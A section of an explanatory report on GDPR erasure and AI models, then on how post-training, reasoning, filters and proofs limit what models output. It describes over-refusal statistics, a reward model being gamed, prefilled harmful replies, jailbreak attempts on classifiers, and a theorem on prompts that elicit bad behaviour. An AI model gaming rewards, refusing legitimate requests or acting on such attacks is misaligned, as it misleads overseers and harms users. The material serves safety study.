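The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, gives people the right to make a company erase their personal data in many circumstances. A company can delete the plumber's page from its files so that future models aren't trained on it, but removing the page's contents from an existing model is harder. The EDPB acknowledges in its draft guidelines on web scraping that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model".

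The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of Ireland's regulator, says that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A company therefore cannot assume that its model contains no personal data to erase just because the model is a set of numbers. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

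For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it must be insignificant. So must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by asking it questions. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

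Removing personal data from a model also matters financially, because it may affect whether a company can lawfully use the model. The EDPB considers that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may make later use unlawful too.

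The standard is an insignificant likelihood rather than an absolute guarantee, but the evidence must still be strong. The EDPB cautions that withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. It names differential privacy as one technique regulators should look for, although no single technique is conclusive.

There is a good case that VaultGemma meets this standard, at least for a person whose details appear in only one sequence. Differential privacy resembles erasing that sequence in advance, because it keeps the trained model close to one that was never trained on it. But the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, including someone whose address appears in hundreds of sequences. The mathematical guarantee gives that person no meaningful protection, so a regulator would have to rely on tests.

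The rules are still changing. Under the opinion, regulators should use the latest European guidance on anonymity, which dated from 2014 when the opinion was issued. The draft anonymisation guidelines are meant to update it, and the public could comment on them until 30 October 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could do to identify people. A developer that publishes its weights would presumably have to consider everyone who might download them.

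Lawyers have criticised the other draft for treating output filters as a remedy. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that filters leave personal data in the weights and only stop it from appearing in outputs. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, and that person can check that it has gone, but nobody can do the same with a trained model. The criticism is strongest for open models, whose users can run the weights without the filter. Someone who fears that strangers will get their phone number from a commercial chatbot may care less whether the number has been deleted or only blocked, provided the block works.

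The draft also suggests unlearning as a safeguard when scraped data includes sensitive details such as health or political opinions, according to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*. Because unlearned knowledge has returned so easily, a regulator would need to test a model again after further training and after its weights are rounded, as well as asking it directly for the removed information.

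Regulators can avoid the problem by stopping the data from reaching the model. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could access. The commission had told them that such training would break the GDPR. Many of the people affected would not have known about the training, because they had only written to someone who used an agent. The commission also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training. If the developer cannot remove their data afterwards, they have to opt out before training starts.

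## Can a model be trained to hold back what it should not say?

Developers can train a model not to produce unwanted text that is already in its weights. Post-training does this well enough that current chatbots refuse most plainly harmful requests. However, it mainly changes which replies the model is likely to produce and leaves most of the information in its weights in place.

### How post-training changes the replies

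Post-training usually begins with imitation. Developers collect good replies, written by people or by another model, and train the model to predict them with the same penalty as in pre-training. If the sample reply to a request for a stranger's address is a polite refusal, training on it makes refusals more likely and other replies less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

The next stage rewards replies that people prefer. Ji and colleagues explain that people first rank some of the model's replies, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those rankings. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In 2022, OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors to rank replies for one such project.

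A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and Ji and colleagues warn that a model can learn to earn high scores without writing what people actually want. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which is usually the one that imitation produced. The training procedure tries to raise the average of

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

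over the replies that the new model writes. In words, this is the reward for reply y in context x, minus β times the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become. The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If β is 0.1, a reply that has become ten times more likely loses about 0.23 points.

Suppose an insult earns one point less than any polite reply, and β is again 0.1. At the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of the insult fall by a factor of e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. If the starting model wrote the insult in one reply in 100, the new model would write it in about one in 2.2 million.

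Neither part of the formula measures what the weights contain, so a model that has memorised a phone number but declines to give it can score as well as one that never learned it. Even unlearning, which is meant to remove the knowledge itself, has often only hidden it.

### Why refusals depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of that year's three outstanding papers.

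Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, began its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version from before post-training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. When researchers started its replies with "I cannot", that rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. This version had received no safety training, but it had learned from ordinary text that people who begin with an apology seldom go on to help.

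Post-training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely. The probability of a harmful reply is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{the rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

If training cuts the first factor to one in a million, the whole reply becomes at least that rare, even if the second factor is still close to one. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two versions of the model assigned at each position in a harmful answer. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

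This is partly because people who write sample replies for training don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no such example to imitate. In the reward stage, a model that has already learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow one.

Qi and colleagues addressed this gap by training the model on 256 examples of recovery, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. In about half of the training cases, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, breaking it off abruptly. They also included ordinary requests with the model's own earlier replies, to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. To test the result, they gave the model the start of a harmful answer and measured how often it continued.

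| Tokens of a harmful answer already written | Harmful continuations, original model | Harmful continuations, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training also reduced the risk that random sampling would produce a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled replies under many different decoding settings, the original model produced harmful replies to 54.9% of the requests, and the retrained one to 11.3%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5, and its results in subjects such as mathematics and programming hardly changed.

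The same finding suggests a way to protect a model during fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, a harmless task, raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, which was much stricter for the first five tokens of a reply than for the rest. The rate then rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

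Llama 2 is old and small, and developers have had time to improve on its safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents training examples in a planned order. The method lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much as standard training did over the whole reply, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. The effect of safety training can therefore extend further into a reply than it did in Llama 2, but these results do not show how far it extends in the leading commercial models.

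Some models' internal activity also contains a usable signal that an answer is harmful, but the models mostly fail to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined this activity partway through harmful answers. The signal became clearer as the answers got longer, but it was strong only when the researchers inserted one of the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. It was much weaker at the words of the answer itself.

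### Can a model stop before it is too late?

A standard chatbot cannot take back text that the user has already seen. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes models that were told to avoid a subject. When asked about it directly, they sometimes answered, then apologised and explained that they were not allowed to discuss it. If a pharmacy assistant did this with the staff number, the user would already have the number by the time it apologised.

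To hold something back, a model has to change course before writing it, and there is good evidence that models can look ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". It could have improvised the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have settled on "rabbit" first and chosen words that lead to it.

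According to the summary in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), the model had two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", active in advance. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "a powerful habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that they also suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound itself, and the line then ended in "jaguar".

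Other models do this too, but perhaps less thoroughly. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the larger Qwen 3 models it tested were preparing a rhyme by the end of the first line, but did not seem to choose the words in between to lead up to it.

Planning a rhyme is different from checking a reply for private data, since a model could plan a sentence around the staff number just as it plans one around "rabbit". However, the experiments do rule out the simple argument that a model can't avoid producing bad text because it writes one token at a time.

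### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models have more room for self-correction, because they can draft an answer, find a problem and discard the draft before the user sees a reply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trains them to use this room:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt, have it reason about difficult requests and answer them, and then delete the rules from the prompts.
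3. Train the model on the results, so that it learns to recall the rules without being given them.
4. Reward answers that follow the rules, using a reward model that has access to them.

OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, was better than the older GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about rules.

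A refusal is also a crude response to an ambiguous request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants electrical details for setting off a fireworks charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question sounded technical but refused when a slightly different wording made it sound sinister, even though both versions asked for the same information.

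For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the reward so that it depends on what the answer contains rather than on what the user seems to intend:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward, while a refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative gets more. But a gain in helpfulness can also outweigh a small loss in safety. With invented scores, for example, a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while one that bends the rules slightly, with a safety score of 0.8 and a helpfulness of 0.9, gets 0.72. How strictly the model follows the rules therefore depends on how much small violations lower the safety score.

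Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts about sensitive subjects. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. For a fairer comparison, they trained two versions of one model that differed only in safety training, one with the new method and one to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, against 87% of the other's. The reviewers found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other's in 30%.

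The remaining failures also became milder. On questions related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Even so, the reviewers, who used their own judgement rather than OpenAI's rules, rated about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's replies unsafe. All the prompts concerned illegal or dangerous activities, so the rate in everyday use would be far lower.

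### Obeying an instruction not to mention something

Word games give a cleaner test of whether a model can avoid saying something, because a program can check whether a forbidden word appears. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models play Taboo in Italian with 194 cards from the board game. A player has to describe a word without using five obvious clues or any words related to them.

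Gemma 3 4B produced a valid description for only 34.0% of the cards when it was not told the forbidden words, and for 91.2% when it was. When gpt-oss-20b was told which words to avoid, it succeeded on 72.2% of the cards with reasoning off and 97.4% with reasoning on. Because the model and cards were the same, this is stronger evidence for the value of reasoning than a comparison between o1 and GPT-4o. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b never used a forbidden word itself, and its few failures involved related words.

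The instruction is harder to obey when the forbidden word is the natural answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions that each had one obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without writing "Paris". Rana first measured P<sub>0</sub>, the probability of the word when nothing forbade it, and then drew 16 replies to each question with the ban in place. The chance of a violation roughly followed

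$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

The model broke the rule in 5% of replies when P<sub>0</sub> was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Individual questions varied widely around this trend. The test was also severe, because the model had to reply with exactly one word and could not decline to answer.

Naming the forbidden word in the instruction sometimes made the word more likely. This happened in 27% of the cases where the model failed to avoid the word and 13% of those where it succeeded. More often, when the model failed, the instruction had made the word less likely, but not by enough. Among the questions with the highest P<sub>0</sub>, the instruction cut the word's probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model succeeded, but only 19 when it failed.

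Researchers do not agree on where in a model the failure happens. Rana traced it to the last six of Qwen's 28 layers. Mann and colleagues, who measured probabilities in other models, found that banning a word often made it more likely, and attributed most of the effect to 15 to 20 small components, mainly in the middle layers. In Rana's experiment, that was the less common pattern.

Training a model to avoid a forbidden topic helps. The models in *Suppressing Pink Elephants* mentioned the topic slightly more often when told to avoid it. After training on examples of good redirection, they usually changed the subject gracefully.

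Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that a banned concept stays active inside small open models seems to hold for commercial ones too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude models were told to copy out a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The concept was less active than when they were told to think about it, but still more active than normal.

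Models have much more trouble controlling their reasoning traces than their answers. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, leading models followed instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, at most 15.4% of the time. For instructions about the final answer, the rates were 37.8% to 69.3%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI welcomes this lack of control because it makes misbehaviour easier to spot, but it also puts users at risk when the trace contains their private details.

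### Can a model tell that it is reciting?

A model could stop reproducing a memorised page if it detected that it was doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue *Harry Potter*, but the researchers had told them to continue an existing text exactly. Such a request is easier to detect than a memorised sentence from somebody's website in an ordinary reply.

The model's own probabilities are not a reliable sign of memorized text either, since stock phrases also have high probabilities. Cooper and colleagues needed a comparison with unseen text to tell memorized text from stock phrases, and a model cannot make that comparison as it writes.

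*Emergent Introspective Awareness* offers indirect evidence. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it afterwards, the model said the word was an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on that activity, not just on the text. In another test, the two best models noticed a planted concept about 20% of the time.

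So models have some access to their own workings, but it is unreliable and might not help with memorised text. The word "bread" stood out because it came from outside the model, whereas a recited passage comes from the model's own calculations, as any other sentence does. The experiments did not test recitation, so it is still unknown whether a model could learn to recognise it.

### Refusing harmless requests

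Training a model to withhold more also makes it withhold things it should provide. When Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number, four refused. He was entitled to it, but a stranger claiming to be him would have typed the same words.

In Otroshi Shahreza's test with invented records, Qwen3 8B refused a few genuine representatives and answered many users who had no right to the data. Making the model refuse more readily would reduce the improper answers but probably increase the mistaken refusals.

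Even a low rate of unnecessary refusals affects many people, because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It would then refuse about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it received. At three billion requests a day, that is about 30 million unnecessary refusals.

Newer training methods have eased this conflict. OpenAI found that o1 answered fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled experiment, the new reward made replies to harmless requests slightly more helpful without making them less safe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise trains models to explain themselves and suggest alternatives. These studies used prompts that were about sensitive subjects or only sounded dangerous, so they do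 not show how often models needlessly refuse ordinary users.

### How far an operator can rely on it

The evidence suggests that models can control their outputs to a limited extent. They can plan around a word, follow rules they have learned and, with suitable training, break off a bad answer partway through. They do all this better when they reason first. They are least reliable at withholding forbidden text when it is the most natural thing to write, such as a secret that exactly answers a customer's question.

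Suppose four customers a day ask the pharmacy's assistant for the pharmacist's mobile number, and it holds back as reliably as gpt-oss-20b did at Taboo with reasoning on, with a success rate of 97.4%. It would give out the number about once every ten days. A word game is only a rough guide, and a leading model might do much better. The pharmacy can make up for an occasional rude reply with an apology, so post-training may be enough protection against rudeness. But a disclosed phone number can't be taken back, so it is still safer to leave it out of the system prompt.

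## Can filters or mathematical proofs guarantee that nothing gets through?

An operator who cannot rely on a model to withhold something can have a filter check each reply before the customer sees it. A filter can find exact text almost without error, but most unwanted content has no fixed wording, and programs that judge meaning make mistakes. Mathematicians have proved that some failures remain possible under certain assumptions, and that developers can rule out a few others completely.

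### Searching for forbidden text

The simplest filter looks for particular words or digits. The pharmacy could use one to block any reply that contains the duty pharmacist's number. GitHub offered a similar filter on a larger scale for Copilot, which suggests computer code. Users could choose to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, according to Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*.

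The researchers built a stricter filter, called MemFree, which acts while the model is writing:

1. The model picks its next token.
2. Software checks whether this token would complete a run of ten tokens that is on a list taken from the training text.
3. If so, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model picks another.

The software stores the list in a compact form called a Bloom filter, which sometimes flags a run that is not on the list but never misses one that is. So no listed run can appear in the output, whatever the user types.

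This guarantee covers only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training text, because the researchers left rarer ones off the list to save space. A plumber's number from a single web page would therefore not be on it. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes instead of 1.6. Even the full list would protect the number poorly. If each digit is a token and the model introduces the number with different wording from the web page's, the filter would step in only at the tenth digit, after the model had written nine correct ones.

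Near-copies also get through. Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, using passages from the training text. The filter made the models' output much less similar to the originals, but some passages survived with a misspelling, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". Many of the closest matches were lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filter raised the output's similarity to the original by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copilot's filter also missed some near-copies because their spacing or capitalization was different.

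A looser filter could also block near-copies, but someone would have to decide how similar a text must be to count as one. Ippolito and colleagues chose a threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it can count too much or too little as copying. For private facts, similarity of wording is the wrong test. "The new head has started dialysis" and "Tom Reed's kidneys are failing" share no words, but they reveal the same illness.

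### Blocking a name

In late 2024, when people asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it stopped partway through its reply, deleted what it had written and showed an error message. Willison (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The problem affected only the ChatGPT apps. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get replies with these names, so the block was in the product around the model, not in the model.

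Several people on the list had complained that ChatGPT made false claims about them. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed that block, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). The newspaper suggests that OpenAI may have blocked some of the other names to avoid more false accusations.

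Blocking a name stops a model from inventing crimes for that person under that name, but it also affects everyone else with the same name. Reuben Binns, a professor at the University of Oxford, told the newspaper that there are "lots of David Mayers out there". A teacher called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to write a letter with his name at the bottom. The block also depended on the exact name. Some people guessed that it was meant for the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" as usual.

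In this episode, users had already read part of the text when the filter deleted it, because ChatGPT displays a reply as the model writes it. Filtering the complete reply before displaying it avoids this problem but makes users wait longer.

### Filters that judge meaning

Developers train classifiers, models that score text instead of writing it, to catch insults or dangerous instructions in any wording. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes one that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. It gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm. The operator sets a threshold and flags every message that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones, so the share of harmful messages caught means little without the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged.

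Three recent tests report both figures. Ovalle and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe replies. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who do not work for a company that sells filters, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Their test of output filters used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless question-answer pairs, with no borderline cases. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters that check users' questions before the model receives them.

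| Filter | Test material | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Reflection's test replies | 93.2% | At most 5% |
| Shieldstral 1.0 3B, the next best | Reflection's test replies | 65.7% | At most 5% |
| Ministral 3B | Clear-cut replies | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Clear-cut replies | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2, used as a filter | Clear-cut replies | 95.4% | 0.0% |
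| Llama Guard 3 1B | Medical questions | Over 98% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Medical questions | Over 98% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Medical questions | 46% | Almost none |

None of these filters caught everything, and their results depended heavily on the test. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the clear-cut harmful replies with no false alarms. In Reflection's test, which included Qwen3Guard, no filter except Iris caught more than 65.7% at the 5% limit. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because Reflection averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes. Reflection's test was also harder, and the company that designed it also made Iris, the winning filter.

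A filter that scores 0.0% for blocking harmless examples may still block some good replies. With only 300 examples, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1%. Waibl and colleagues ran the test five times, but on the same examples each time, so the repetition does not lower this limit.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so a filter cannot satisfy everyone. Other models labelled much of the text that Reflection used to train Iris. When three people labelled a sample of the same replies, the models' labels matched the majority's in 83% of cases.

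Most filters are small models because larger ones cost more to run. In Waibl and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds to check a reply and cost $0.95 per thousand replies, while Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds and cost about $0.09. Checking three billion replies a day would cost roughly $2.9 million a day with GPT-5.2 and $260,000 with Qwen3Guard. Running many checks at once would lower the Qwen3Guard figure further.

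### Why rare failures are hard to filter

Suppose one reply in 100,000 is bad. A filter catches 99% of the bad replies and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the good ones, which is better than any result in the table can establish. Out of 100 million replies, it would produce these results:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad replies | 990 | 10 |
| 99,999,000 good replies | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

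The filter makes bad replies a hundred times rarer, but for every bad reply it blocks, it also blocks about a hundred good ones, because good replies are so much more common. If r is the share of replies that are bad, c the share of bad replies caught and f the share of good replies wrongly blocked, then

$$\text{share of blocked replies that are bad} = \frac{r\,c}{r\,c + (1-r)\,f}$$

which comes to about 1% here. For half of the blocks to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000. At three billion replies a day, the same filter would let 300 bad replies through and block three million good ones.

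At the same rates and 200 replies a day, the pharmacy's assistant would write a bad reply about once every 16 months, and one would get past the filter about once every 137 years. The filter would also block about 73 good replies a year, but customers who wanted those answers could phone the shop.

A second filter can clear many of the good replies that the first one wrongly flagged. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for its Claude models. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. In the example above, suppose a second filter rechecks everything the first one flagged, again catches 99% of the bad replies, and clears 99% of the good ones. Wrongly blocked replies fall from 100,000 to about 1,000, but the bad replies that get through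 rise from 10 to 20, because each now has two chances to pass.

An operator who worries more about missing bad replies than about blocking harmless ones can use two filters and block any reply that either one flags. If each filter misses 1% of bad replies and their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad reply in 10,000 gets past both. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar things. If half of the bad replies that escape the first filter also escape the second, 50 in 10,000 get through.

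*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's new system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic reports that its earlier version raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. The example's false-block rate of 0.1% is therefore realistic for a good filter. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the new system, no single attack drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is strong evidence of protection, but some attacks may have obtained answers to a few of the eight.

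### A proof that a prompt can bring back rare behaviour

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can make a behaviour likely however rare it normally is. Making a behaviour very rare is therefore not enough to keep it from appearing.

The proof treats a model as a mixture of two parts, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

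$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Here P<sub>−</sub> is the ill-behaved part of the model, P<sub>+</sub> is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. If a call centre has a million clerks and one is always rude, a caller is very unlikely to reach that one. But someone who reads a transcript full of rude remarks will start to suspect that the rude clerk took the call, and will expect the next remark to be rude too. In the proof, ill-behaved text in the prompt likewise raises the weight of P<sub>−</sub>, which makes ill-behaved output more likely.

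After a prompt s, the odds that the next sentence comes from the ill-behaved part are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

The second fraction measures how much better the ill-behaved part predicts the prompt. Suppose each sentence in the prompt is e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to come from the ill-behaved part. Each sentence then adds one unit of evidence on a logarithmic scale. If α is one in a million, the odds change as follows:

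| Sentences in the prompt | Chance that the ill-behaved part writes the next one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

In general, if each sentence adds β units of evidence, the odds are even after about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

sentences, which is 13.8 in this example. Because the formula uses the logarithm of α, making the behaviour much rarer helps surprisingly little. Cutting α from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the number of sentences, to 27.6.

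The full theorem uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. It assumes that the ill-behaved part's average score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt, and that sentences from that part supply more than β units of evidence on average. A prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

can then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With the same values of α and β, getting within 0.1 of γ takes about 17.5 sentences.

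Wolf and colleagues also considered defences that require a longer prompt to overcome. Software can draw several replies and show only the best, but drawing 100 replies adds just 4.6 sentences to the required prompt in this example. Good standing instructions at the start also add to it, roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's polite answers count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the other person has to write more text to outweigh them.

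To see whether the numbers were realistic, the researchers measured Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model. Nobody can separate a real model into the two parts, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the ill-behaved part. For behaviours such as being disagreeable, they estimated that about three sentences were enough to make the odds even. β was about five times smaller in the version of the model from before post-training. The researchers therefore conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring back.

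The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but it doesn't show that customers will type it. A question about the pharmacy's opening hours, for example, provides almost no evidence for an ill-behaved part.

### How much depends on the mixture

Any model's output can be written as a mixture of two parts, so the first formula assumes very little. The strong assumption is that one part stays bad after every possible prompt. An early critic of the theorem misread this condition and proposed a counterexample, but later withdrew it. The same exchange produced a better objection, that the proof depends mostly on the mixture assumption.

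A model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in a thousand can always produce bad sentences, but no prompt can make them more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model, because no part of it is always bad. The chance of ten bad sentences in a row is 10<sup>−30</sup>, and longer runs are even less likely. In the call centre, this would mean that every clerk is normally polite but occasionally slips, so one rude remark would not change the chance of another.

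Real models do respond to their prompts. GPT-2 continued hostile text in a hostile tone, and Grok became more offensive in threads that were already offensive, much as the mixture would predict. But models can also change course, and Llama 2 did this much more often after Qi and colleagues trained it to recover from a bad start. In a model trained this way, a stretch of harmful text can be a sign that a refusal is coming. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how well the mixture describes real models.

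### Can a filter remove what training leaves behind?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, offer a simpler proof that does not need a mixture. They describe post-training as multiplying the probability of each reply y by some factor g(y). If H is the set of harmful replies to a prompt, their total probability after training is

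$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_{y \in H} g(y)\,P_{\text{old}}(y)$$

If training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor above zero, and at least one harmful reply was possible before, the total probability of harmful replies stays above zero. Ordinary training meets these conditions because softmax gives every token some probability. The total can reach zero only if the probability of every harmful reply is cut to exactly zero, which requires a judge who can recognise all of them.

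This proof is sound but limited, because a factor of 10<sup>−30</sup> satisfies it as well as a factor of one half. Dutt and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a filter which can query the model only a limited number of times must let some harm through. This makes sense only for filters that have to choose one of the model's own replies. A filter that replaced every reply with "Please ask our staff" would let nothing harmful through, though it would also make the assistant useless.

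The researchers tested filters of that kind. The simplest filter drew up to 64 replies to each prompt and kept the one that seemed least risky. The prompts included cybersecurity requests written to draw out harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful with 1 reply to choose from | With 16 | With 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

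Dutt and colleagues say the rates level off above zero. But the largest model's rate fell by a quarter between 16 replies and 64, so it may not have reached its lowest point.

These floors are also far too high to come from the tiny probabilities in the proof. If every reply from Llama had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, all 16 replies would be harmful for fewer than one prompt in a million, and a good filter could nearly always find a harmless one. The remaining 28% must come from prompts that drew harmful replies almost every time, or from a filter that failed to pick the harmless ones.

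It is also uncertain whether the replies were harmful. A program labelled them by looking for signs such as technical terms about attacks, step-by-step instructions and phrases of refusal. It could count an ordinary security lesson as harmful and miss a dangerous answer written in plain language. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked the labels and that the results are not definitive lower limits.

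In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety in every case. Their proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and, like the other two proofs, do not give a failure rate for an actual product.

### Replies approved in advance

An operator can get a guarantee by limiting what the model can write. In constrained decoding, a developer describes every permitted reply, either in a list or in a grammar (a set of rules for building replies). At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted reply and sets the probability of all the others to zero, so the model can't choose them.

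If the pharmacy approves 200 answers and none contains the staff number, no prompt can make the assistant print the number. Neither Wolf's theorem nor Dutt's first proof applies, because the software has reduced the probability of every other reply to exactly zero. The guarantee depends only on the list and on the software enforcing it correctly, so the quality of the model doesn't affect it.

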